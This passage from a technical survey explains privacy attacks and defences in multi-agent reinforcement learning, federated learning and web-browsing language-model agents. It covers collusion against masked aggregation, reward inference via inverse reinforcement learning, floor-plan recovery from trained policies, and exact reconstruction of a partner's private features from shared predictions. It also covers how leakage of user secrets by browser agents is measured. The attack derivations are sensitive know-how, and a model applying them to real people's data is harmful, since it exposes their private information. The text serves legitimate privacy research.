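and have agent 2's message exactly. They have not broken the secret sharing. The sum is the protocol's intended output, and they already knew everything else in it. With only two agents, each can always do this alone. In a larger team, everyone but the victim has to collude, so a team of $P$ agents is safe against at most $P - 2$ colluders.

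Ahluwalia, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation*, measured what an attacker can do with messages exposed in this way. They studied distributed optimization rather than reinforcement learning. Three simulated plants producing liquid nitrogen, oxygen and argon coordinate their schedules to use cheap electricity. In each round, every plant sends its planned shipments to a coordinator, which needs only the total.

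The plants hide their plans with random numbers called masks. Each pair of plants agrees on a mask, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the total. With three plants, this takes three transmissions per round, compared with 15 for secret sharing routed through the coordinator. Coordination cut the network's costs by about 20% over a simulated month.

In the attack, the coordinator and two of the plants collude against the third. They remove the masks and recover its true messages, then search for the private cost coefficients that best explain them. The attackers also know the plant's operating mode in every hour, its stocks at the start of each day, its production limits and the ratios between some of its costs. Ahluwalia and colleagues measured the relative reconstruction error,

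$$\frac{\lVert \hat{c} - c \rVert}{\lVert c \rVert}$$

where $c$ holds the true coefficients and $\hat{c}$ the estimates. An error of 0 means exact recovery, and guessing zero for every coefficient gives 1.

They varied the number of days on which messages leaked (5, 15, 21 or 31) and the number of rounds leaked per day (one to five), repeating each combination 100 times. Adding days reduced the error most. Extra rounds from the same day helped much less because they came from the same plant state and forecasts and were strongly correlated. The attackers needed about a month of messages to recover the coefficients accurately.

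Some of that accuracy may come from the attackers' background knowledge. The shortest test used five days of leaked messages, so the experiment doesn't show how well they could have guessed without any messages. The plants' data were also synthetic. The private coefficients stayed the same all month, so each day gave the attackers more evidence about the same secret. In a reinforcement learning team, the closest equivalent would be something stable about an agent, such as where its owner lives, rather than any single observation.

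### PE-VDN in StarCraft

Secret sharing protects the messages, but a trained network can reveal its training data through the actions it chooses. PE-VDN therefore trains with differential privacy. Each agent averages its gradient over an episode and scales it down if its length exceeds a limit $C$, which bounds the influence of any one episode. The agent then sums the gradients in the batch and adds Gaussian noise scaled in proportion to $C$.

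Gohari and colleagues tested the scheme in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, on the 3m map, where three agents fight three enemies. Without the noise, PE-VDN won about as often as ordinary VDN and more often than independent learners. With the noise, the team achieved 80% of ordinary VDN's win rate, at $\varepsilon = 2.90$ and $\delta = 4.9 \times 10^{-4}$.

An $\varepsilon$ of 2.90 means that one episode can make any outcome up to about 18 times as likely, apart from the small allowance for $\delta$. Gohari and colleagues cite a guideline of $\varepsilon$ below 3 and $\delta$ below $1/n^{1.1}$, where $n$ is the number of training records. Their $\delta$ meets the second limit for up to about 1,000 records. Training ran for roughly 400,000 steps, so the agents collected more than 1,000 episodes unless episodes averaged 400 steps or more.

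An episode can affect training only while it is in the replay buffer, so the calculation of $\varepsilon$ accumulates the episode's privacy loss over $B$ rounds instead of the whole of training. An extended version of the paper also divides the result by the buffer throughput, which the published theorem leaves out. Both versions report $\varepsilon = 2.90$, but their formulas agree only if the throughput is 1.

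The win rate also needs qualification. Training with noise was unstable, so Gohari and colleagues saved the network whenever its win rate passed a rising threshold and penalized later versions for straying from the saved one. The steadier of their two performance curves shows these saved networks, and the other shows the network still in training, whose performance fluctuated.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the messages. The agents add noise to their gradients only after computing the exact sum, so two colluding agents on this three-agent map would get the third agent's message without noise. Gohari and colleagues report no reconstruction attack on either the messages or the trained agents, so there are no scores to compare with those from the drone experiment.

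After PE-VDN, differential privacy remained difficult to apply to reinforcement learning with neural networks. Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025), in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, wrote that no work had tackled such problems convincingly, even in fairly low-dimensional settings. Their algorithm protects whole trajectories, meaning sequences of observations, actions and rewards.

### Noise on the messages themselves

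An agent can protect its messages from colluding teammates by adding noise before it sends them. *DPMAC* (Zhao, Ze and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a game in which every agent holds a private bit and tries to guess the sum of all the bits. Each agent reports its true bit with probability $1 - p$ and otherwise reports the result of a coin flip. A report is then false with probability $p/2$, and setting $p = 2/(e^\varepsilon + 1)$ gives $\varepsilon$-differential privacy.

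The noise distorts the total in a predictable way, so a recipient who knows $p$ can correct for it. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $p$ is about 0.54. If 60 of 100 teammates hold a 1, about 54.6 of them will report a 1 on average. Subtracting the 26.9 expected from coin flips and dividing by 0.46 gives 60 again. The corrected estimate is typically off by about 10, which may be acceptable for a total of 60. With two teammates, the typical error is about 1.4 on a total that can only be 0, 1 or 2, so this kind of noise reduces accuracy much more in small teams.

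DPMAC applies the principle to messages that agents send while they act. Each agent generates its messages with a neural network and adds Gaussian noise to them. The networks train with this noise, so senders learn to produce messages that are still useful after noise is added, and recipients learn to interpret them. In three simulated tasks, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and 1, DPMAC usually did as well as or better than agents that sent no messages. Two older communication methods with added noise did worse than agents that sent no messages. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, DPMAC still did well on two tasks but clearly worse on the third, in which agents chase prey.

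These values of $\varepsilon$ apply to a single step. Protecting all the messages in an episode of $T$ steps at the same level takes $T$ times the noise variance, so an episode of 25 steps needs noise with five times the standard deviation. The guarantee also covers only the messages, but Zhao and colleagues built DPMAC on MADDPG, whose central critic trains on every agent's observations and actions.

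Newer work on distributed control and optimization provides privacy guarantees that cover an agent's entire message history. In *Communication-Efficient Differentially Private Gradient Tracking for Distributed Optimization via Local Updates* (2026), agents add fresh Laplace noise to every message. Given all earlier messages, the proof bounds how much a change in one agent's data can affect the probability of its next message, then combines these bounds over all rounds. The total stays finite over an unlimited number of rounds only if each round's privacy loss shrinks quickly enough, as with 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1.

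Agents may not always have to add the noise themselves. *To What Extent Can Inherent Communication Noise Guarantee Privacy* (2026) proves that, under suitable conditions, natural noise in the links between moving agents can bound the total privacy loss for each agent's control preferences, which are the private data in this setting.

### Sharing rankings instead of values

Ahmed and Ghasemi (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Actor-Critic for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduce each message to one of three values. In their method, PPDAC, each agent has a private reward but also acts to help the others. A server picks two stretches of time for each agent to compare. The agent scores each stretch from its own records, adding the rewards it received to the value it expects from the final state. It sends 0 if the first stretch scores higher, 1 if the second does,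 or 0.5 if the scores are close.

Each agent averages the other agents' answers and trains a network to predict which of its own actions they would favor. It uses that prediction as an extra reward, so it learns to help the others without seeing their observations, actions or rewards.

An answer still reveals something about an agent's rewards, so agents can randomize it. With probability $z$, the agent picks one of the three answers at random, and otherwise it answers truthfully. Random picks are sometimes true by chance, so the probability of a true answer is

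$$(1 - z) + \frac{z}{3} = \frac{3 - 2z}{3}$$

and the probability of each false answer is $z/3$. Differential privacy limits the ratio between the probabilities of the same answer under two different true preferences. That ratio is at most $(3 - 2z)/z$, and therefore

$$\varepsilon = \ln\left(\frac{3 - 2z}{z}\right)$$

| $z$ | Chance of a true answer | Chance of each false answer | $\varepsilon$ |
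|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 7% | 2.56 |
| 0.4 | 73% | 13% | 1.70 |
| 0.8 | 47% | 27% | 0.56 |

An attacker who considers the three preferences equally likely has a one in three chance of guessing correctly before seeing an answer. Seeing an answer raises the chance to 73% when $z$ is 0.4 and to 47% when $z$ is 0.8.

The randomization did little to hurt performance in the tests. In a game where two agents in separate rooms collect coins, PPDAC earned far more reward than independent learners even at $z = 0.8$, and only slightly less than with no noise. With three agents, it did best at $z = 0.4$. Ahmed and Ghasemi suggest that this could be chance or a side benefit of noise in training, and they ran each setting only three times. In a second game, where agents gather food in a shared space, they tested values of $z$ up to 0.4, and PPDAC matched a method whose agents share all their experience.

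These values of $\varepsilon$ apply to one answer, but the server requests many. If ten answers reflect the same preference and $z$ is 0.4, the true answer should appear about seven times and each false one about once. The combined $\varepsilon$ could be as high as 17, which offers almost no protection.

Ahmed and Ghasemi limit their guarantee to agents with disjoint observations, meaning that no agent sees any part of what another sees. If observations overlap, an attacker can tell when another agent is in a similar situation again, group that agent's answers by situation, and average out the noise to infer its rewards. They suggest RAPPOR, which stores a noisy answer and reuses it, as a possible defence. An agent that can watch another may also infer its intentions from its actions, however noisy its answers are. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the food-gathering game, where every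 agent sees the positions of all the others.

In the two-agent coin game, each agent has one lever that puts a coin in the other's room and one that puts a bomb there. When a coin appears, the agent in that room knows which lever the other just pulled, even though they are in separate rooms, and the randomized answers don't hide that action.

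## What agents reveal through behaviour when they send no messages

An agent that sends no messages can still leak information if anyone can watch what it does or query its trained policy. Attackers can use that behaviour to infer the agent's goals or the layout of the place where it trained. The independent drones in Yuan and colleagues' experiment scored 0.23 because their attacker saw nothing. That score doesn't cover an observer standing below the drones, who would have seen every move.

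Reconstruction error is also harder to interpret here. Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so an attacker's estimate can be far from the true rewards and still predict everything the agent will do.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make a given behaviour optimal, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed the inverse approach in 2000, partly to model how people and animals learn, according to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to hackers, and *IR³* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned language models.

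The same method can expose preferences that an agent's owner wants to keep private. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of forest rangers whose patrols could show poachers where the animals are.

Suppose a ranger's drone patrols a three-by-three grid. At each step it moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays put. It earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the top-right cell, where the rhinos are, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A poacher sees that the drone flies to that cell and stays there, wherever it starts. If the poacher knows that only one cell has a reward, he can infer where the rhinos are.

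If other cells might have rewards too, the drone's behaviour only limits what those rewards could be. Let $x$ be the reward for a step that ends in the bottom-left cell. A drone that stayed there forever would earn $x + 0.9x + 0.81x + \dots = 10x$. Flying to the rhinos takes four moves, and the first three earn nothing, so flying there is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. The drone therefore leaves the bottom-left cell whenever $x$ is below 0.729. From seeing it leave, the poacher learns that this cell is worth less than 73% of the top-right one, but not whether it has any animals.

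*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that even a reward of zero everywhere fits the observed behaviour, because every plan is then equally good. Attackers therefore need a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell chose a reward under which the observed behaviour earns more than every alternative by a margin. Maximum-entropy methods instead assume that the agent usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, so how often it takes an action indicates how much it values that action.

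Some observers can start inferring an agent's reward before the agent has finished learning. The observer in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) sees the agent's successive parameter estimates $\theta_k$ and calculates the gradient of the reward as $(\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k)/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the step size.

### Recovering a floor plan from a trained policy

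Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, studied an attacker who tries to learn about an agent's environment by querying its trained navigation policy. The agent moves around a 7-by-7 grid, guided by distance readings in eight directions. The attacker knows the rewards and the agent's possible observations, actions and starting positions, but not the floor plan.

The attack uses a genetic algorithm. It generates random floor plans, trains an agent on each one and scores the plan by how closely its agent's choices match the target's. It keeps the best plans, replaces the rest with recombined and slightly altered versions, and repeats the cycle.

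On 20 test plans, the attack correctly identified 95.83% of cells as wall or free space when it had access to the policy's probability for each action, which is about two errors in 49 cells. With access to only the chosen action, it correctly identified 89.55%, which is about five errors.

Random search got 69% and 61% of cells right, but it used the policy's outputs to choose among plans, so it isn't a blind guess. The error of a blind guess depends on how much of each plan is wall. If 30% of cells were walls, guessing that every cell is free would get 70% right, more than random search did. With walls coded as 1 and free cells as 0, the mean squared error is the share of wrong cells, and the variance is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. The attack would then have explained $1 - 0.0417/0.21 \approx 80\%$ of the variance with action probabilities and about 50% without them.

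Pan and colleagues also tested an attacker who has a list of candidate environments and must identify the one used in training. The attacker trains many policies on each candidate, records how well they perform on all the others, and trains a classifier on the results. The classifier picked the right build of a one-legged robot from six options 81% of the time (chance is 17%). For a simulated racing car, it picked the right road surface from five options 94% of the time, which could reveal the weather or the road material.

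These attacks work because policies memorize their surroundings. When Pan and colleagues removed every obstacle from the map, one of their agents kept following its old route. They expect much less leakage from policies that generalize to new environments, but did not test this. Their attacker could query the policy in any situation, whereas someone watching a real robot sees only the situations that arise.

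### Adding noise to hide the rewards

Wang and Hegde (2019), in *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces*, tried to block inverse reinforcement learning with differential privacy. Their algorithm adds noise to the q values at every update. An attacker could query those values in infinitely many situations, and existing methods would need ever more noise to cover them all. The noise is therefore a random continuous function, which covers every situation at once. Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, use the same kind of noise for agents that weigh gains and losses as people do.

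The guarantee makes two reward functions hard to tell apart if they differ by at most 1 in every situation. Its strength depends on the scale of the rewards. In the ranger's grid, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee covers any two possible locations for the rhinos. If the rhinos' cell were worth 100, moving them would change two rewards by 100 each, and the effective $\varepsilon$ could be 100 times as large.

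In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Husain and colleagues (2021) tested whether such noise stops an attack in practice. They applied eight private training methods, including Wang and Hegde's, to 24 versions of FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid. They used nine privacy settings, from $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to no noise. Their attack framework, PRIL, assumes the attacker knows the grid and the trained policy. It searches for a reward function that makes the policy optimal by a large margin, and favours functions whose rewards are small in total.

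Prakash and colleagues rescaled the true and recovered rewards and compared them using several distance measures, including one closely related to RMSE and a count of cells with the wrong sign. The distances showed no clear trend as $\varepsilon$ changed. Prakash and colleagues concluded that the private methods fail to protect rewards.

Another possible explanation is that the attack recovered so little from the noiseless policies that there was almost nothing left for noise to hide. Comparing its error with that of a blind guess would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but Prakash and colleagues compared the private policies only with noiseless ones. Pictures of some recovered rewards do show real obstacles and rewarding areas, so the attack recovered some information.

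The repeated runs are also suspiciously alike. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the noise in one method had a standard deviation of 83, but the variance of the recovered rewards between runs was only about $10^{-19}$. Noise that large would normally produce a different policy each time. Prakash and colleagues fixed the random seed, so the runs may not have been independent.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

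A deeper problem is that the distance between two reward functions can be large even when they lead to identical behaviour. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is called potential shaping. Over a sequence of moves, the discounted additions cancel in pairs:

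$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As $T$ grows, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. The second depends only on where the agent starts, so every plan from the same start gains or loses the same amount and the best plan stays the best.

An agent moves along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C. At each step it can stay or move to an adjacent cell, and it earns 1 for every step that ends in C. The attacker recovers a reward function shaped by $\Phi(A) = 0$, $\Phi(B) = 10$ and $\Phi(C) = 20$, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

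| Move | True reward | Shaping | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| B to B | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B to C | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| C to B | 0 | −11 | −11 |
| C to C | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The squared errors add up to 371, so the RMSE is $\sqrt{371/7} \approx 7.3$. By this measure, the attack did far worse than blind guessing, which has an error of only 0.45, and the variance explained is about −259.

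But the recovered rewards predict the agent's behaviour perfectly. Going from B to C and staying there is worth 10 under the true rewards and $9 + 0.9 \times (-10) = 0$ under the recovered ones. Staying in B is worth 0 under the true rewards and −10 under the recovered ones. Both values are 10 lower under the recovered rewards, so going to C is still better by 10.

More observation doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function consistent with a fully known maximum-entropy policy $\pi$:

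$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\nu_{t+1}(s')\right]$$

The attacker can determine the first term from the policy, but the behaviour does not constrain $\nu$, which can be any function of state and time that is zero at the end of the task.

In PRIL's experiments, the rewards depended only on the agent's current cell, which rules out most reward shaping. This restriction doesn't remove the ambiguity in the ranger's grid, where any $x$ below 0.729 fits the observed behaviour.

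### A distance that ignores shaping

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. Such functions have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount. The paper's measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), gives equivalent functions a distance of 0.

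EPIC starts by removing the shaping from each reward function:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

where $m(s)$ is the average reward for a move from $s$ with a random action and a random next state, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over all starting states. For the move from B to C in the corridor, with all cells equally likely, the recovered rewards average −10.67 for moves that start in C, −0.67 for moves that start in B, and −0.67 overall. The result is $9 - 9.6 + 0.67 + 0.6 = 0.67$. The true rewards give $1 + 0.3 - 0.33 - 0.3 = 0.67$ as well.

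EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two processed functions over a chosen set of moves and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent functions score 0 and exact opposites score 1. An attacker whose estimate is uncorrelated with the truth scores $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, which is the natural baseline for blind guessing.

The measured distance between two reward functions depends on which moves go into the comparison. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true one except near a rarely visited spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Agents trained on Mirage performed badly, but its distance from the true reward function was 0.017 when they sampled moves from an agent acting at random. The distance was 0.397 when they added moves from an expert.

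The averages in the first step can also include impossible moves, such as a jump from A to C, for which a learned reward function may give meaningless values. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) tries to avoid this problem. A low score also doesn't always mean that the two functions lead to similarly good behaviour. Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by following the wrong function, but *STARC* (2023) proved that measures like EPIC provide no such limit relative to the range of rewards possible in a given environment.

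For privacy, there is the further problem that EPIC averages over many moves, while a poacher may need only one cell.

### Misleading the observer

Chirra and colleagues used EPIC to compare two ways of hiding rewards from someone who watches an agent act. The older method makes the agent behave as randomly as possible while still earning a set minimum reward. They proved that this method fails against an observer who knows the exact policy and uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Such an observer recovers a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, however low the minimum is.

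Suppose three sites are worth 1, 2 and 3. An agent using the older method might visit them 30%, 33% and 37% of the time. Its choices look almost random, but each share is about 10.5% larger than the one before, so an observer who has seen enough visits can infer both the order of the values and the equal gaps between them.

Chirra and colleagues' own method, Max Misinformation, sends the agent to misleading places by giving it an anti-reward for actions that an optimal agent would rarely take. In one version, the anti-reward is minus the natural logarithm of the optimal agent's probability of taking the action, so an action with a probability of 1% earns 4.6 and one with a probability of 87% earns 0.14. The agent maximises its total anti-reward while earning the required minimum of real reward.

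The table gives the EPIC distance when the observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state. Higher distances mean better protection, up to about 0.71.

| Task | Older method | Max Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated tasks | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 by 5 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 by 10 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Four Rooms, 9 by 9 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Four Rooms, 13 by 13 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
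| Cyber Security | 0.70 | 0.67 |

In Cyber Security, a task where a network administrator switches between configurations, the older method scored 0.70 on EPIC. This suggests the observer learned nothing, although the proof shows that the observer recovers the correct order of policies. The score and the proof can be compatible, because the proof covers a single environment, while EPIC ignores only differences between reward functions that would never matter in any environment. In a separate test on this task and two others, an observer saw only ten runs of the older method, and a policy trained on the recovered rewards earned nearly as much as the optimal one.

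In another comparison, Wang and Hegde's noise did almost as well as Max Misinformation, with distances of 0.58, 0.67 and 0.67 on three tasks, against 0.58, 0.69 and 0.72 for Max Misinformation. These scores seem to conflict with the conclusion that noise fails to protect rewards, though the two studies used different attacks and distance measures. The noise's main drawback was that the agent's performance varied widely and had no guaranteed minimum.

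Chirra and colleagues also tested observers who know that the agent is deceiving them. These observers grouped the places the agent visited and tried to explain only one group. They did worse than observers who assumed the behaviour was not deceptive. A stronger observer could search for a reward function that would make Max Misinformation produce the observed behaviour.

### Language-model agents on the web

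Researchers studying language-model agents now often test whether an observer can infer a particular fact about the user. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave browser agents a secret on one website and a task on another, and told them not to disclose personal details. For example, an agent learned that its user belonged to a trade union and then had to register the user for an event, either through the union or by choosing "Continue without an organization". Across all scenarios, agents given a secret chose the action that matched it in 61.1% of sessions.

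That figure should also be compared with the rate expected from blind guessing. An agent choosing at random among three possible secrets and one neutral option would match its secret a quarter of the time. Shahriar and colleagues changed the secret between sessions and also ran agents with no secret, which helps distinguish leaks from fixed preferences.

An observer may also learn from the overall pattern of an agent's requests. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes attacks that use an agent's searches and page visits to reconstruct what its user asked for.

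However, not every difference in behaviour is a leak. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a classifier compared 244 pairs of runs that differed only in a private fact. It told the runs in a pair apart 56.6% of the time at one run length, clearly above chance, but only about 50% of the time at a shorter and a longer one. The researchers attribute the peak to how they built the dataset.

*Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used similar pairs to train a shopping agent to act the same whatever the private fact was. It measured leakage by the observer's advantage, which is 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect identification. On tasks that required talking to a store's assistant, training cut the advantage from 80.9 to 3.1, meaning the observer's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 52%. The agent also completed more of its tasks.

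He and colleagues prove a limit that covers every possible observer, but it requires exact probabilities for everything the observer might see. They estimated these probabilities with a language model, so the figure of 3.1 applies only to the observer they tested. In their initial tests, almost all of the leakage came from messages to the store's assistant, so the result is weaker evidence about agents that only click.

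## Recovering features and images from shared predictions

Someone who watches an agent sees one action at a time, whereas a classifier's prediction usually includes a probability for every class. In vertical federated learning, where organizations hold different data about the same people, an attacker who has the model can sometimes use these probabilities to calculate another organization's data exactly. In federated distillation, where clients share predictions about public data instead of gradients, a server has produced likenesses of people in photographs it never received, although it already had masked, blurred or younger pictures of them.

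### Solving for an applicant's missing data

In *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) consider a bank that assesses credit card applications with help from a fintech company. The bank knows each applicant's age and income, and the company knows their deposits and how often they shop online. They train a model together, and the bank gets a copy to check and explain its decisions. For each new applicant, they run a cryptographic protocol that discloses only the predicted probability of each class.

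The attacker is the bank. It knows the model's parameters, its own two features, the predicted probabilities, and the range of each missing feature, but it has no sample of the company's data. It tries to recover an input the model receives at prediction time. The model never trained on this applicant and can't have memorized anything about them, so the leak comes from the calculation of the prediction.

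If the model is a logistic regression, it gives each class $k$ a score, which is a weighted sum of the features:

$$z_k = x_{\text{bank}} \cdot \theta^{(k)}_{\text{bank}} + x_{\text{company}} \cdot \theta^{(k)}_{\text{company}}$$

The softmax function then turns the $c$ scores into probabilities:

$$v_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The bank sees the probabilities but not the scores. Taking logarithms gives $\ln v_k = z_k - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The last term is the same for every class, so it disappears when the bank subtracts one class from the next:

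$$\ln v_k - \ln v_{k+1} = z_k - z_{k+1}$$

With $c$ classes, there are $c-1$ such differences, and each gives a linear equation in the missing features. (There are no further equations, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.) If the equations are independent, the bank can recover up to $c-1$ missing features exactly.

Luo and colleagues give an example with three classes and these weights:

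| Class | Age | Income | Deposit | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

The applicant is 25 and has an income of 2,000. The model returns probabilities of 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. For the first two classes, the difference in logarithms is $\ln(0.867/0.084) = 2.334$. The bank's own features account for $0.02 \times 25 - 0.0003 \times 2000 = -0.1$ of it. With $d$ for the deposit and $s$ for the shopping figure, that leaves

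$$0.0003d + 0.01s = 2.434$$

For the second and third classes, the difference is 0.539 and the bank's features account for 2.05, so

$$-0.0002d + 0.03s = -1.511$$

The solution is a deposit of about 8,012 and a shopping figure of about 3.05. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the error comes from rounding the probabilities to three decimals.

If the second equation had been $0.0006d + 0.02s = 4.868$, it would have been twice the first and added no information. A deposit of 8,000 with a shopping figure of 3.4 would then fit as well as a deposit of 7,000 with a shopping figure of 33.4.

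The experimental results matched the algebra. On an 11-class dataset for diagnosing faults in electric drives, the MSE was 0 with up to ten features missing. On two datasets with two classes, recovery was exact only when a single feature was missing.

### More unknowns than equations

When the unknowns outnumber the equations, infinitely many solutions can fit. Luo and colleagues take the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is easy to compute but can be a poor guess. Suppose the bank knows only that $x_1 + 3x_2 = 0.9$ and that both features lie between 0 and 1. The smallest solution is $(0.09, 0.27)$, which is close to one end of the possible range and could be as far as about 0.85 from the true values. The midpoint of the range, $(0.45, 0.15)$, is at most about 0.47 from them.

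Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, use central points of this kind to recover features more accurately than earlier attacks. They also show that if only one feature is missing, an attacker who has enough predictions can recover it perfectly from just the signs of the parameters.

A decision tree returns only a class, so there are no probabilities to put into equations. The bank can instead rule out paths through the tree. In Luo and colleagues' example, a tree has five paths from root to leaf. Only two are compatible with an applicant who is 25 and earns 2,000, and only one of those leads to the predicted class. That path requires a deposit above 5,000, so the bank learns a lower limit for the deposit. If several paths remain, the bank picks one at random. Squared error doesn't suit these guesses, and Luo and colleagues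 count how often the guessed path takes the correct branch.

Neural networks and random forests need a different attack. If 40 of a forest's 100 trees vote for a class, there are more than $10^{28}$ possible sets of 40 trees to consider. Luo and colleagues instead train a second neural network, the generator, on predictions that the bank has collected over a week or a month:

1. The generator takes an applicant's known features and some random numbers, and outputs a guess at the missing features.
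2. The bank feeds the known and guessed features into the shared model.
3. It compares the resulting prediction with the real one and adjusts the generator to reduce the difference.

For example, if the real prediction was 0.7 and the generator's guess produces 0.5, the bank adjusts the generator to reduce the difference. The bank never needs to see the true values of the missing features. Many guesses would fit any single prediction, but the bank trains one generator for all the applicants, which pushes it towards relationships that hold across them. For a random forest, the bank first trains a neural network to imitate the forest, because it can't trace errors back through the trees.

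### Half the error of random guessing

In one test of the generative attack, Luo and colleagues used a bank marketing dataset with 20 features, hid 40% of them and scaled every feature to between 0 and 1. The model was a two-class logistic regression, which gives one equation for the eight hidden features.

| Method | MSE per feature |
|---|---|
| Generative attack | 0.122 |
| Without the attacker's own features | 0.171 |
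| Without random numbers | 0.151 |
| Without a limit on how much the guesses vary | 0.147 |
| Direct search for values that fit, with no generator | 0.286 |
| Random guessing | 0.246 |

The attack's MSE is half that of random guessing, but random guessing is a weak baseline. Luo and colleagues drew their random guesses either evenly between 0 and 1 or from a bell curve around 0.5. The randomness itself adds error, which an attacker could avoid by answering 0.5 every time. For an even draw $U$ and a true value $x$,

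$$\mathbb{E}\left[(U - x)^2\right] = \frac{1}{12} + (x - 0.5)^2$$

so the constant answer would have an MSE of about $0.246 - 0.083 = 0.163$. If the figure comes from the bell curve, whose variance is 0.0625, the constant answer would score about 0.183.

The attack's RMSE is 0.35 on features that run from 0 to 1. Without the predictions, the best guess for each feature is its mean, which does at least as well as guessing 0.5 every time. The attack therefore explains at most 25% of the variance if the random guesses were drawn uniformly, or 34% if they were drawn from the normal distribution. The predictions leaked some information, but far less than in the cases with enough equations.

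The average also hides differences between features. The attack recovers features better when they correlate with the bank's own data or with the predictions. Luo and colleagues suggest that a bank knowing someone's income should trust its estimate of their deposit more than its estimate of their shopping. Neural networks leaked more than the simpler models, and the error fell as the bank collected more predictions.

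### Coarser, noisier and distorted scores

Rounding predictions to one decimal stops the equation-solving attack but hardly affects the generative one. If the company and the bank round the probabilities in the example to two decimals, the bank still estimates a deposit of about 8,220, although its estimate of the shopping figure drops to 2.1. With one decimal, the probabilities become 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Luo and colleagues found that rounding to one decimal made equation solving worse than random guessing. The generative attack did about as well as before because it relies on patterns across many applicants, which remain in the rounded predictions.

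They also tried dropout, a training technique that reduces memorization, but it raised the attacker's error only slightly. That fits with the applicants' data not being in the model's training set.

Luo and colleagues consider differential privacy unsuitable here. The private record is the input, so the guarantee would have to hold for any change to that record. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, two applicants of the same age and income could differ in their chance of approval by a factor of at most 1.65, however different their deposits. The company's data could then have little influence on the decision, which would defeat the purpose of working together.

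Hiding the model's parameters would block these attacks, but the bank could no longer check the model or explain its decisions. Other attacks may still be possible. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes one in which the attacker uses auxiliary data to train a substitute for the other party's part of the model, then infers private yes-or-no features from the intermediate results that the parties exchange.

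*PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences against the generative attack. The table gives the results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, at the middle of three attack strengths.

| Defence | Attacker's MSE | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | – |
| Rounding to two decimals | 0.103 | −0.01 |
| Rounding to one decimal | 0.106 | −0.01 |
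| Order-preserving encryption | 0.307 | 0 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 0.7$ | 0.541 | −50.5 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 0.965 | −63.7 |
| PRIVEE-U | 20.5 | 0 |
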